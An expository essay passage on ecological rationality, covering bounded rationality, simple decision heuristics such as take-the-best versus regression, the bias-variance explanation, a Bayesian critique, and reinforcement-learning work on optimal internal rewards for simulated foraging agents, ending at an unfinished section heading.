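# Ecological rationality of human heuristics and social drives, and what happens to them in a more capable mind

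## What it means for a shortcut to fit its environment

Ecological rationality is the fit between a mental shortcut and the environment in which someone uses it. The term comes from the psychology of decision making, where it represents one side of a long argument about whether people who rely on rules of thumb reason badly. The idea also applies to hunger, pity and the wish to be well thought of. Like rules of thumb, these developed in particular surroundings and in minds with particular limits, and they may have quite different effects once the surroundings or the limits change.

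In the 1950s, the American economist and psychologist Herbert Simon attacked the standard picture of a decision maker with complete information and unlimited power to calculate. He argued that real people have *bounded rationality*. They look at options one after another and stop at the first that is good enough, which he called satisficing. A couple looking for a house, for example, might settle on a minimum standard and buy the first house that meets it. Sometimes the best option can't be found. Chess has an optimal line of play, but Gigerenzer and Brighton point out in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009) that neither a grandmaster nor a chess computer can find it, because the search would take too much computation.

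In 1990 Simon compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, with the structure of the task as one blade and the computational capability of the person doing it as the other. Rational behaviour depends on both. Todd and Gigerenzer (2003), in *Bounding rationality to the world*, take this to mean that we can't judge whether a strategy is rational by looking only at the mind. *The Ecological Rationality of Situations* (Todd and Gigerenzer, 2020) gives the example of patients who follow the rule "trust your doctor". They do well where doctors understand health statistics and gain nothing from ordering extra procedures. But in a survey of 824 American surgeons and other specialists at high risk of lawsuits, 93% reported ordering tests or treatments partly to protect themselves. Where doctors do this, the same rule leads to needless scans and surgery.

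### Heuristics, cues and drives

A *heuristic* is a decision rule, conscious or not, that ignores part of the available information (Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier, 2011, *Heuristic decision making*). An outfielder running to catch a high ball, for example, adjusts their speed to keep the angle of their gaze constant. They can ignore wind, spin and air resistance, even though all three affect where the ball lands.

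The angle of gaze is a *cue*, an observable sign that a person or animal responds to in place of the thing that matters. Cues can be surprisingly accurate. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe how an ant judges the floor area of a crack in a rock where its colony might nest. The ant runs around inside for a fixed time, laying a scent trail, and then leaves. When it returns, it runs around again and judges the area by how often it crosses the old trail. In nests of half the area, ants crossed their trails 1.96 times as often.

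A *drive* is an innate source of reward or aversion that shapes what an agent learns to want. Examples include hunger and the distress most people feel when they hear a child crying, which counts as a social drive because other people set it off. (*Instinct* covers a drive together with the behaviour it produces.) A heuristic is a way to choose, given what the chooser already wants, whereas a drive determines what the chooser finds rewarding. For example, a hungry diner in a foreign restaurant might use the heuristic of copying and order whatever the next table is having. If the diner had a reliable review of every dish on the menu, there would be no reason to copy, but the drive, hunger, would be unchanged.

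A better thinker can discard a heuristic because it serves their wants badly. It is much less clear what reason anyone would have to discard a drive, other than that it interferes with their other drives.

### Why a shortcut can be the right design

A shortcut might beat a more elaborate method for any of four separate reasons, and extra brainpower does not affect them all in the same way.

Thinking takes time and effort. A shopper who compares two brands of rice on price alone may miss the slightly better one, but has more time for other things. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, add that the world keeps changing while a person deliberates, so a decent answer can be more useful than an excellent one if it comes sooner. Faster thinking that takes less effort removes this reason for using shortcuts more clearly than it removes the other three.

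Data are scarce and noisy. Harry Markowitz, the economist who worked out the mathematically optimal way to spread savings over investments, divided his own equally among the options. Collins, in *Four perspectives on human decision making*, passes on Gigerenzer's defence of this: the optimal rule has to estimate its inputs from past returns, and it would have needed 500 years of them to beat the equal split. A faster computer would not have helped Markowitz. A longer record would have. (Take-the-best, a rule that decides on the strength of a single cue, gains from the same scarcity.)

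One kind of error can do far more harm than another. A walker who leaves every doubtful mushroom in the ground misses some edible ones but stays alive. Lieder and Griffiths use mushrooms to explain why even perception should err on the side of caution, since mistaking a poisonous mushroom for an edible one is much worse than confusing two edible ones. Better eyesight or a good field guide leaves fewer mushrooms in doubt, but the reason for caution about the rest is just as strong.

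Finally, evolution can supply only a crude cue. Genes can tie pleasure to something the senses already detect, such as sweetness, but they cannot encode an instruction to eat whatever a nutritionist would recommend. This is why people enjoy diet cola, which tastes sweet but contains almost no energy. Extra knowledge helps least here, because diet cola still tastes sweet to people who know what is in it.

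### Three research programmes

Psychologists have disagreed for decades, sometimes heatedly, about how strong each of these reasons is.

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began the *heuristics and biases* programme in the 1970s. Their experiments showed that people depart systematically from logic and probability theory. In anchoring, for example, people's numerical estimates stay too close to the number they started from. *Ecological rationality and economics* (Ortmann and Spiliopoulos, 2023) quotes a later passage in which Kahneman described the aim as "a map of bounded rationality", with the fully rational agent of economics as the starting point. On this view, heuristics are fast and often serviceable, but they err in predictable directions. This suggests that a mind with more resources would err less often and give answers closer to those of the rational agent.

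Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and their collaborators argue that we should judge a heuristic by how well it works in the environment where people use it, an approach they call *ecological rationality*. Their main example is overconfidence. People taking general-knowledge quizzes tend to be surer of their answers than their accuracy warrants, but Gigerenzer and two colleagues found in 1991 that this bias disappeared when they drew the questions at random from a real domain instead of picking them. Todd and Gigerenzer report that a later review of more than a hundred studies confirmed the result. If so, part of the apparent bias came from how researchers chose the questions.

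Todd and Gigerenzer also hold that a shortcut can beat a better-informed method. A novice who has heard of only one player in a tennis match can pick that player to win. *Environments That Make Us Smart* reports that the pooled name recognition of novices picked 72% of the winners in the men's matches at Wimbledon in 2003, against 69% for the experts' ratings. Three points in one tournament is a slim margin. Oddly, the rule requires some ignorance, since someone who recognises every player cannot use it.

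Ecological rationality therefore implies that extra information and computation need not help a mind with more resources, and may hurt it, even when they take no extra time or effort. Gigerenzer and Brighton hold that more typically becomes harmful past some point, not that less is always better. Their claim also seems to concern prediction from limited experience, so a mind with vastly more data would be working under different conditions. Ortmann and Spiliopoulos, who openly support this programme, would resist that objection. They cite recent comparisons, some with large data sets, in which simple heuristics performed competitively with machine learning.

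The third programme, *resource rationality*, keeps the idea of an optimum and moves it. Lieder (2020) redefines rationality as reasoning and deciding by the strategies that make the best possible use of the mind's limited resources. Lieder and Griffiths put this into a formula, which in simplified form reads

$$h^* = \arg\max_{h \in H_B} \big( E[u(\text{result})] - E[\text{cost of running } h] \big)$$

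Here $H_B$ is the set of heuristics that a given brain $B$ can carry out, $u$ measures how good the result is for the person, and the cost is the value of whatever else the person could have done with the same time and attention. The best heuristic, $h^*$, has the largest expected benefit after subtracting that cost. People don't have to calculate this themselves. Lieder and Griffiths suppose that evolution, childhood development and lifelong learning have already largely solved this problem, and that people inherit or learn the resulting rules.

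For a more capable mind, the best heuristic has to be worked out again. Lieder and Griffiths treat the brain's limits as fixed, but they note that a large enough change in them may call for a fresh analysis. If each step of thought takes fewer resources, or if $H_B$ grows to include operations that were out of reach, a different $h$ may be best. It might still be a simple one. In a second version of the formula, they require only that a heuristic be the best available given what people and their ancestors have been able to learn about the environment, and even unlimited computation would not add to that information. On this point the second and third programmes are closer than their rhetoric suggests.

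An obvious weakness of resource rationality is that a theorist who is free to assume any cognitive limits can make almost any bias look optimal. Lieder and Griffiths accept this, and write that the limits must be ones people actually have and that researchers need to measure them independently.

The formula also shows what all three programmes leave unexplained, because it takes $u$ as given and solves for $h$. A drive is part of $u$, so making thinking easier changes how a person pursues the drive's object but not the object itself. One could write a similar problem one level up, with reproductive success as the goal and the drive as the thing to adjust. The drive would then also be a solution shaped by limits. But the creature that has the drive did not solve this problem, and becoming more intelligent does not lead it to work out a new solution.

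### When the environment moves: sugar and fat

The taste for sugar and fat is the standard example of what can go wrong. According to the usual account, energy was scarce for most of human history, sweet and fatty tastes marked energy-rich food, and people who enjoyed those tastes ate better than people who did not. Manufacturers can now supply both sugar and fat in any quantity. Ultra-processed foods, which are industrial products made with ingredients that home cooks do not use, often contain a lot of both. A Brazilian obesity association notes in its 2022 *Position statement on nutrition therapy for overweight and obesity* that natural unprocessed foods do not offer this combination (milk is perhaps a near exception). Such a case is called a *mismatch*, because a cue that once tracked something useful no longer does, and the drive misfires.

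Sweetness in a doughnut still reliably indicates energy, but more energy no longer means better health. In diet cola, sweetness no longer indicates energy either.

*Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial in which 20 adults spent four weeks in a hospital research ward. Each spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on an unprocessed one, in random order, and ate as much as they liked. The researchers matched the meals on offer for calories, sugar, fat, salt and fibre. People ate 508 kilocalories a day more on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kg, while they lost 0.9 kg on the unprocessed diet.

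That is a large effect for two weeks, but it does not prove that modern food hijacks ancient tastes, though writers often cite it as proof. Both menus offered about the same amounts of sugar and fat, and the participants rated them about equally pleasant. But they ate the ultra-processed meals faster, and that food, excluding drinks, had roughly 85% more energy per gram. *Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing?*, a later review, looks to energy density and eating speed for the explanation. If there is a mismatch in these data, it may lie in fullness signals rather than in tastes, because those signals perhaps come too late when the food is soft and dense.

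In a newer and longer trial, *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*, Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025) gave 55 overweight or obese adults in England two eight-week diets, both designed to follow official British advice on healthy eating. Participants lost 2.06% of their body weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05% on the ultra-processed one. Processing therefore seems to matter somewhat even when the nutrients follow the advice, but people who normally got two thirds of their calories from ultra-processed food still lost weight on a more nutritious version of it. They also rated the flavour of the minimally processed diet lower, so taste remains a possible cause of the difference.

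The result most relevant to the textbook story is preliminary. This Is Tucson, a local news site, reported that in a second trial by Hall, the first 18 participants ate about 1,000 kilocalories more a day on an ultra-processed diet chosen to be especially energy-dense and "hyperpalatable" (unusually hard to stop eating). When the researchers changed those two qualities, participants ate less, although the food was still ultra-processed.

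None of these trials tests the historical half of the claim, and it is hard to see how a feeding trial could. A mismatch claim requires that people respond to a cue, that the cue used to track something useful, and that it no longer does. Researchers can observe the first and third, but they have to infer the second because it concerns people long dead. The unprocessed menu in Hall's ward doesn't show how those people ate either, since its ingredients came from a supermarket. Lieder and Griffiths remark that ecological rationality itself assumes that evolution has fitted the human mind to its ancestral environment. Anyone free to imagine that environment can find one in which almost any present-day folly made sense. Better tests separate the cue from what it is supposed to stand for and check which one people follow, but even these establish only what the cue is, not its history.

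### When the mind moves

Explanations of mismatch nearly always point to a change in the environment, one of Simon's two blades, but the other, the mind's computational capacities, can change too. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) traces much of what is distinctive in human thought to three limits: people have short lives in which to learn, a single brain to compute with, and no way to copy the contents of one mind into another. Machines need not share these limits, and Griffiths expects those that don't to lack some familiar features of intelligence.

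Subgoals are the clearest case. The fastest human solvers of the Rubik's cube take around 50 moves and work through intermediate stages, in some methods starting with one complete side. Researchers have used computers to prove that 20 moves are always enough. The shortest solutions, which are stored in an enormous lookup table, have no such stages. Griffiths argues that a planner with enough computation doesn't need subgoals and can go straight for the final goal.

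A subgoal can drop out in this way because it is only a method, but the taste for sugar would remain. Someone who understood nutrition perfectly and could plan without limit would still find doughnuts delicious, and would be better than anyone else at getting them or avoiding them. People have already changed their environment to satisfy this taste, using chemistry and engineering to fill the shops with cheap sweet food. Added capability might make a heuristic or drive unnecessary, improve it, or merely make it more effective at the wrong thing. Which of these happens depends on what limit the heuristic or drive makes up for, and what follows if that limit is removed.

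## Simple decision rules that predict better than complex ones

Take-the-best is a heuristic for judging which of two things ranks higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants. Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein published it in 1996. They had expected it to be slightly less accurate than standard statistical methods because it was simpler, but it predicted city sizes better. This is a *less-is-more effect*, in which more information or computation past some point makes judgements worse, even if it takes no extra time or effort.

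### Deciding on one cue

Someone who uses take-the-best needs a list of yes-or-no cues and a rough idea of how reliable each one is. Gigerenzer and Brighton measure this by a cue's *validity*,

$$v = \frac{R}{R+W}$$

where $R$ is the number of past comparisons in which the cue pointed to the right answer and $W$ the number in which it pointed to the wrong one. Comparisons in which both cities have the feature, or neither does, do not count. The procedure has three steps:

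1. Go through the cues in order of validity, starting with the highest.
2. Stop at the first cue on which the two cities differ.
3. Choose the city that this cue favours.

If no cue separates the cities, the person guesses.

Suppose the question is whether Arden or Brill has more inhabitants. Both cities are invented, and so are the numbers.

| Cue | Validity | Arden | Brill |
|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 0.95 | no | no |
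| Top-division football team | 0.90 | yes | no |
| Trade-fair site | 0.80 | no | yes |
| Fast rail link | 0.70 | no | yes |
| University | 0.60 | no | yes |

Neither city is the capital, so the person next checks whether each has a football team. Arden has one and Brill does not, so the person stops searching and answers Arden. The remaining cues all favour Brill, but the person never looks at them.

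Two other methods use the whole table. *Tallying* counts the cues favouring each city and ignores how reliable they are, so Brill wins by three to one. *Multiple linear regression*, the standard tool of social scientists, weights every cue so that the weighted sums match past outcomes as closely as possible, allowing for overlap between cues. Regression could favour either city here, depending on those outcomes.

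Which answer is better depends on how much the cues overlap. If they are independent pieces of evidence, we can multiply their odds. A validity of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1 for Arden, while the other cues give 4 to 1, 7 to 3 and 3 to 2 for Brill, which multiply to 14 to 1. The probability that Brill is larger is then 14/23, or about 61%, so take-the-best has picked the less likely city. But cities with trade fairs tend to have fast trains and universities too. If those three cues largely repeat one another, the evidence for Brill might be little stronger than the trade fair's 4 to 1, and Arden is more likely to be the larger city.

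### The contest over twenty data sets

In the 1970s, the psychologist Robin Dawes and others had already found that tallying, with its equal weights, predicted almost as well as regression with carefully estimated ones, and sometimes better. Gigerenzer and Brighton recall that distinguished members of Dawes's audiences told him this was impossible. But the comparison was slightly unfair, because the researchers had tested only regression on new data.

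In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein corrected this and added take-the-best. They collected twenty real data sets, ten of them from a textbook on regression. The problems included which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate, which of two houses sold for more, and which of two mammals slept longer. The researchers turned every continuous cue into a yes or a no by splitting it at the median, which removed detail that regression could otherwise have used. Each method learned from one part of a data set and then made choices about the rest. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, give the averages:

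| Method | Cues used | Correct on known data | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression fit the data it had learned from best of the four, but its accuracy fell nine points on new data, while each of the others fell four. On the new data, take-the-best beat regression by three points using less than a third of the cues. That lead is small (guessing would score 50%), but hardly anyone had expected one. When Gigerenzer's group asked audiences beforehand, experienced decision theorists consistently predicted that take-the-best would do five to ten points worse than regression.

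The minimalist rule is take-the-best with the cues in random order. Todd and Gigerenzer write that even one reason picked at random "can do the trick", which seems overstated, because ordering the cues by validity added six points of accuracy, twice the margin between take-the-best and regression. Deciding on one cue works well only for someone who knows roughly which cue is best, which they have to learn from experience.

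Regression is not a very strong benchmark, so Nick Chater and colleagues later compared take-the-best with a small neural network and other machine-learning methods on the city problem. Take-the-best matched or beat them when the methods learned from no more than 40% of the cities, but did worse when they learned from more. Chater's test included the training cities, which favours methods that memorise them. In 2006 Henry Brighton repeated the comparison using only unseen cities in the test, and take-the-best was the most accurate at every sample size. Gigerenzer and Brighton report the same result for most of the twenty data sets. These were small problems and small networks, so we can infer little from the result about a modern network trained on billions of examples.

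### Bias, variance and noise

Why would a method that fits the known data better predict new data worse? The usual explanation splits a method's expected error into parts. Suppose that $f(x)$ is the true relation between the cues and the thing to predict, $y$ is a new observation, and $\hat f(x)$ is the prediction a method makes after learning from one sample. Then

$$E\big[(y-\hat f(x))^2\big] = \underbrace{\big(E[\hat f(x)]-f(x)\big)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{E\big[(\hat f(x)-E[\hat f(x)])^2\big]}_{\text{variance}} + \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}}$$

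where the averages run over all the samples of a given size that the learner might have happened to get. Bias is the distance between the method's average prediction and the truth. Variance measures how much its predictions jump about from one sample to another. Noise is the randomness in the world that no method can predict. (The formula is exact for squared errors in numerical predictions. For choices between two cities, which are simply right or wrong, it is a guide.)

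A flexible method can follow almost any pattern, so its bias is low. But it also follows accidents of the sample, which differ from sample to sample, so its variance is high. Statisticians call this *overfitting*. Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate it with the daily temperature in London in 2000. They drew samples of 30 days and fitted polynomials to them, from a straight line (degree 1) up to curves with many bends. The higher the degree, the more closely the curve fit the 30 days. But a polynomial of degree 4 predicted the other days best, and beyond that the predictions got worse. They then invented a climate in which the true pattern was a polynomial of degree 3. A polynomial of degree 2 still predicted better than one of degree 10, even though only the latter could match the true pattern.

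Take-the-best predicts well because it has low variance. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared it with a "greedy" version that recalculates each cue's validity using only the comparisons that earlier cues left undecided. The greedy version takes more computation, accounts for overlap between cues and fits known data better, but on the city problem it predicted worse than plain take-the-best and about as badly as the machine-learning methods. The two versions differ only in how they order the cues, so the recalculated order must have caused the worse predictions. The recalculated validities rest on fewer and fewer comparisons, so chance affects them more.

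Ignoring overlap can still make predictions worse. In one of two artificial environments that Gigerenzer and Brighton built, the greedy version, which accounts for overlap, had lower variance and predicted more accurately.

### When the other cues cannot change the answer

There are environments in which a person who stops at the first useful cue gives up nothing. Suppose that the best way to combine the cues is to add them up with weights $w_1, w_2, \dots$, and that take-the-best looks at them in the same order. If each weight is larger than all the later ones together,

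$$w_i > \sum_{k>i} w_k$$

then take-the-best and the weighted sum always choose alike. Weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 meet this condition, because 4, 2 and 1 add up to only 7. Once the first cue favours Arden, the other three can't outvote it even if they all favour Brill. Alphabetical order works in the same way: "azure" comes before "baa" whatever letters follow the first.

When the cues are independent, no method can beat take-the-best if the logarithm of each cue's odds, $\log\frac{v_i}{1-v_i}$, is larger than the sum of the logarithms for all later cues. The table for Arden and Brill doesn't meet this condition, because football's odds are 9 and the later cues' combined odds can reach 14. With a validity of 0.95, football would have had odds of 19, and the later cues could not have overturned it.

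Both results assume someone who already knows the right cue order. A learner has to estimate it from a sample and may get it wrong. Take-the-best lost to its greedy version in an artificial environment where each cue outweighed the later ones, so it had no bias there and lost because its variance was higher.

### Splitting money equally

The best-known practical case is the equal split that Markowitz chose for his own savings. *Optimal versus naive diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared it with 14 models, including Markowitz's rule and several extensions designed to cope with uncertain estimates, on seven sets of market data. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, each model used ten years of returns to choose a portfolio for the next month, and the ten-year window then moved forward a month. None of the 14 consistently beat the equal split on return for the risk taken,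 on the safe return an investor would accept in place of the portfolio, or on the amount of trading required.

The difficulty is the number of estimates required. For 25 assets, Markowitz's rule requires an expected return and a variance for each asset and a covariance for every pair, which makes 350 numbers. For 50 assets it requires 1,325. Ten years of monthly returns provide only 120 observations per asset. The equal split involves no estimates, so its statistical variance is zero. It is almost certainly biased, since some assets are better than others, but the models' estimation errors harm performance more than that bias does.

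DeMiguel and his co-authors also calculated how much data Markowitz's rule would need to outperform the simple rule. With figures typical of the American stock market, it would need about 3,000 months (250 years) for 25 assets and 6,000 months (500 years) for 50. Gigerenzer cites the 500-year figure in Markowitz's defence.

Many retail managers use a similar rule of thumb, counting a customer as lost after nine months without a purchase. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite a comparison in which the rule predicted who would stop buying more accurately than a statistical model of each customer's purchases.

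### Less information, or a better prior?

In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018), Parpart, Jones and Love accept that simple rules often beat regression but argue, contrary to the usual conclusion, that discarding information is never the best strategy. In their view, regression does worse because it gives too much weight to a small sample, and the remedy is to reduce that weight without ignoring the sample.

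Their argument uses Bayesian inference, in which a learner starts with a *prior*, meaning beliefs held before seeing the data, and adjusts it as data come in. The stronger the prior, the more data it takes to shift it. A common form of regression with a prior chooses the weights $w$ by

$$\hat w = \arg\min_w \big\{ \|y - Xw\|^2 + \theta\,\|w\|^2 \big\}$$

Here $X$ holds the cues and $y$ the outcomes of past comparisons. The first term measures how badly the weights fit those outcomes, and the second penalises large weights. With $\theta = 0$ there is no penalty, and this is ordinary regression. As $\theta$ grows, all the weights shrink towards zero, but that alone does not affect a choice between two cities, which depends only on the weights' relative sizes. Parpart and her co-authors also assume that the learner already knows which way each cue points, for example that a football team is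 a sign of a larger city. They prove that, as the prior becomes infinitely strong, the weights become equal relative to one another, so the rule becomes tallying.

They derive take-the-best from a different prior, one that treats the cues as if they did not overlap. A weak version of this prior again gives ordinary regression, while an infinitely strong one reduces each cue's weight to a measure of its validity, and the learner decides by the most valid cue that separates the two options. Each heuristic is at one end of a scale with regression at the other, and the models in between use all the data but discount some of it.

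The researchers tested these models on the same twenty data sets, with 1,000 random splits between learning and testing for each sample size. An intermediate prior predicted best in every data set. Ordinary regression also predicted better than tallying when the directions of the cues were given. Part of its poor performance in 1999 therefore came from samples so small that it produced the wrong direction for a cue. It might, for example, have linked extra bedrooms to a lower house price, a mistake few house buyers would make.

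This objection largely defeats the strong claim that people can do better by discarding information than by using it in any way. It does less damage to the claim that simple rules are good ones to use. The results show which strength of prior worked best on each data set, but someone facing a new problem has to choose the strength in advance or estimate it from the same scarce data. Several of the 14 investment models, for example, were Bayesian or had other protection against estimation error, and they still could not reliably beat the equal split. A good enough prior would presumably have done so, but nobody had one.

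Parpart and her co-authors leave open how people make decisions. The intermediate models may be too hard for a brain to run, in which case heuristics are an approximation that takes less computation after all. Or people may weigh all the evidence and only look as if they are using take-the-best.

### The reply from ecological rationality

Gigerenzer has never much liked Bayesian reconstructions of this kind. His history of the dispute, *The rationality wars* (2024), treats Bayesian updating and expected-utility theory as parts of the "logical rationality" that became the foundation of economics during the Cold War.

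Fu and Sridharan (2026), two computer scientists who build on Gigerenzer's work, respond directly to Parpart in *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent*. They object that her result covers only a few basic heuristics in simple domains, and that it assumes the possible states of the world and their outcomes are known. The objection about simple domains is odd, since Gigerenzer's own group had chosen those twenty data sets to show what heuristics could do. The objection about known states is stronger, because a prior spreads belief over a list of possibilities, and in much of life nobody can write that list. Fu and Sridharan distinguish *risk*, where the possibilities are known, from *uncertainty*, where they are not, and say that under uncertainty the optimal solution is ill-defined.

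In a lecture abstract published by National Taiwan University's psychology department (台大心理系, 2026), Gigerenzer makes the same distinction and adds that heuristics often predict at least as accurately as complex strategies, including some machine-learning algorithms. Katsikopoulos and Gigerenzer (2025) set out conditions under which such rules perform well or badly in *Fast-and-frugal heuristics*.

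The appeal to uncertainty only partly answers Parpart. Take-the-best earned its reputation on problems where the possibilities were known, such as which of two houses had sold for more, and an intermediate prior did better on those problems. The case for heuristics in situations that nobody can list in advance needs separate evidence, and Fu and Sridharan offer a little. They built a household assistant that guesses which object a person means by a vague request such as "fetch me a snack". It uses simple heuristics based on the user's past requests, together with a store of knowledge about objects. In simulation, it outperformed assistants based on a large language model, GPT-5.1. But one of its main heuristics is a weighted tally with weights learned from experience, which is close to the kind of intermediate model Parpart recommends.

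The two sides may be closer than either admits. Katsikopoulos (2024), in *Human and Artificial Decision Making*, observes that heuristics are typically sparse (they use few cues) and that engineers also deliberately optimise some machine-learning models to be sparse. Everyone in the dispute agrees that a learner with little data needs a strong bias. They disagree about whether to describe this bias as ignoring information or as having a prior, and about how often anyone can find a prior good enough to beat the simple rule.

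### More computation, more data, better priors

More computation alone does not remove the advantage of a simple rule, and using it to fit the known data more closely may make predictions worse. With only twenty comparisons of houses to learn from, regression already finds the best-fitting weights, so a computer a million times faster will return the same weights. The faster computer could instead try all 3,628,800 possible orders of ten cues, whereas take-the-best ranks them by validity. Todd and Gigerenzer expect such a search to fit the known data slightly better, but on new data the simple order can be more accurate.

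Simple rules can lose their advantage with more data. Parpart's group reanalysed the house prices, with 22 houses and ten cues. Take-the-best beat regression when both learned from 20 comparisons, but regression won when they learned from 100. Todd and Gigerenzer acknowledge that the all-knowing intelligence imagined by the French astronomer Laplace would never overfit, because nothing would be uncertain to it. The amount of data needed varies enormously, though. Even if an investor had 250 years of monthly returns, the oldest would come from a very different market.

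Better priors can remove it too, and here computation helps indirectly. An agent that had studied thousands of other prediction problems might have learned how much cues usually overlap and how quickly their weights fall off, and could apply that knowledge to a problem with only twenty examples. It would still be relying on data, but from those other problems. Without such experience, it could set aside a few of the twenty examples to test priors of different strengths, although a test on so few cases would be unreliable.

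A more capable mind can also still use simple rules, and may be better at finding them. Todd and Gigerenzer describe a scheme for classifying heart-attack patients with at most three yes-or-no questions. A patient whose systolic blood pressure has fallen below 91 is at high risk. Otherwise, a patient younger than 62.5 is at low risk, and an older one is at high risk only if their heart is beating abnormally fast. This scheme classified patients more accurately than some much more complex statistical methods. A doctor can apply it in moments, but Todd and Gigerenzer note that working out such a scheme can take a great deal of computation.

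## Simulated foragers whose best reward depends on how well they plan

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, the *agent*, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. At each step the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward, which may be zero. Over time it learns a *policy*, a rule for which action to take in each situation. Some agents also build a model of their surroundings from experience and use it to plan ahead, with reward playing the role that drives play in an animal.

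The obvious choice is to reward a program only for what its designer wants, such as winning at chess. This gives little guidance to a program that can't look far ahead, because a win comes only at the end of a long game. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) suggests that it may help to reward such a program for capturing the opponent's queen as well, even though the designer doesn't care about queens. A much stronger program would not need the extra reward, and might give up a won game to take a queen.

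### Choosing what a learner should want

The *optimal reward problem* turns this choice into a piece of mathematics. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the objective reward, by which a designer or natural selection judges behaviour, from the internal reward that the agent itself pursues. The problem is to find the internal reward that makes a given agent score highest on the objective reward. In a slightly simplified form of Sorg's notation,

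$$R^* = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} E\big[\,U(h) \mid h \sim M\langle G(R)\rangle\,\big]$$

Here $G(R)$ is the agent when it pursues internal reward $R$, and $M$ is its environment. Their interaction produces a history $h$ of everything the agent observes and does, and $U(h)$ is that history's score on the objective reward. The designer searches a set of candidate rewards, $\mathcal{R}$, for the one with the highest expected score. Everything else about the agent stays fixed, including how well it learns and plans.

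If the candidates include the objective reward, the best internal reward does at least as well as the objective one. It may do better, and may look quite different. In evolution, reproductive success is the objective reward, and drives, including social ones, are internal rewards.

Singh and colleagues show how a taste for play could arise in this way. Their simulated animal lives in a small grid with two boxes in the corners. A closed box contains food, but the food escapes unless the animal eats it immediately after opening the box. The score is the amount of food eaten. In one version, the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so the animal cannot score during that time. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one penalised hunger, but much less at the moment a box was opening. An animal with this reward spent the period without food running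 between the boxes and opening them, so it had already learned how to get to them when food appeared.

### Three corridors and a worm

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested how the best internal reward changes as an agent gets better at planning. Their agent was a simulated bird in a three-by-three grid. The rows are corridors, closed at the right end and separated by walls, so the bird can change corridors only at the left. A worm lies at the right end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the right end of one of the other two. The objective reward is 1 for each worm eaten and 0 otherwise.

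The bird sees the whole grid, including the worm, and learns from experience where each action leads. Its one limit is how many steps ahead it can plan. A bird with planning depth $d$ chooses the action with the highest value of

$$Q_d(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\hat{T}(s'\mid s,a)\Big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{d-1}(s',a')\Big], \qquad Q_0 = 0$$

where $s$ is the present situation, $a$ an action, and $\hat{T}(s'\mid s,a)$ the learned probability that the action leads to situation $s'$. The factor $\gamma$, set at 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. The formula adds up the rewards the bird expects over the next $d$ steps and takes no account of anything beyond them.

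In the worst case, the bird is at the end of the top corridor and the worm is at the end of the bottom one. The bird needs six moves to get there and a seventh step to eat, and the reward arrives on the eighth. A bird that plans eight steps ahead can therefore always find a route to the worm, but one that plans only three steps ahead often can't. If it is rewarded only for food, all its options then look equally worthless, so it moves at random until it happens to get close enough.

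The researchers gave the bird an internal reward with two parts:

$$R = \beta_E\,\phi_E + \beta_c\,\phi_c, \qquad \phi_c = 1-\frac{1}{c}$$

The food part, $\phi_E$, is 1 just after a meal and 0 otherwise. The recency part, $\phi_c$, is a bonus that grows with $c$, the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The bonus is 0 if the bird repeats an action immediately and 0.9 if it returns to it after ten steps. The weights $\beta_E$ and $\beta_c$ set how much each part counts. A bird with a positive recency weight sweeps through the corridors instead of dithering, which brings distant worms within its planning range.

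For each planning depth from 0 to 9, the researchers searched for the weights that led the bird to eat the most worms, and compared the result with that of a bird rewarded only for food. At depth 0 the bonus made no difference, because a bird that doesn't plan acts randomly whatever its reward. At depths 1 to 7 the bonus helped a great deal, most of all at intermediate depths. In some cases a bird with the bonus ate at least as many worms as a food-only bird that planned two steps further. From depth 8 the bonus had no benefit, because the food reward alone produced the best possible behaviour.

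Sorg and colleagues expect the same pattern for other kinds of limits. An extra reward should help an agent only if the agent is capable enough to use it but not so capable that it doesn't need it.

### When the bird cannot see the worm

In a second experiment, the bird could plan any number of steps ahead, but it could see the worm only when standing on the same square. It also kept no record of which corridors it had already checked, because its learned model treated each observation as a complete description of the world.

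| Bird | Food weight | Recency weight | Worms per step | Steps per worm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0.0060 | 167 |
| Food reward alone | 1 | 0 | 0.0000086 | about 116,000 |
| Best mixture found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 0.0745 | 13 |
| Unbounded | – | – | 0.1153 | 9 |

With only the food reward, the bird ate fewer than two worms in a run of 200,000 steps, far fewer than a bird that moved at random. After finding food at the end of a corridor, it predicted that food might be there again, went back, found nothing, and stayed to try again. Unlimited planning made things worse by committing the bird firmly to a bad prediction. In a similar world, Sorg later found that birds with a fixed food reward ate less when they planned several steps ahead than when they planned only one. Capability has several parts, and an agent that gains one may do worse until it gains another.

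The recency bonus made the bird leave the empty corridor. The bonus had to be large to outweigh the false predictions, so the best mixture puts nearly seven times as much weight on recency as on food. With this mixture, the bird ate about 65% as often as the unbounded agent, which kept track of the corridors it had checked and planned accordingly.

### The same weights in a perfect forager

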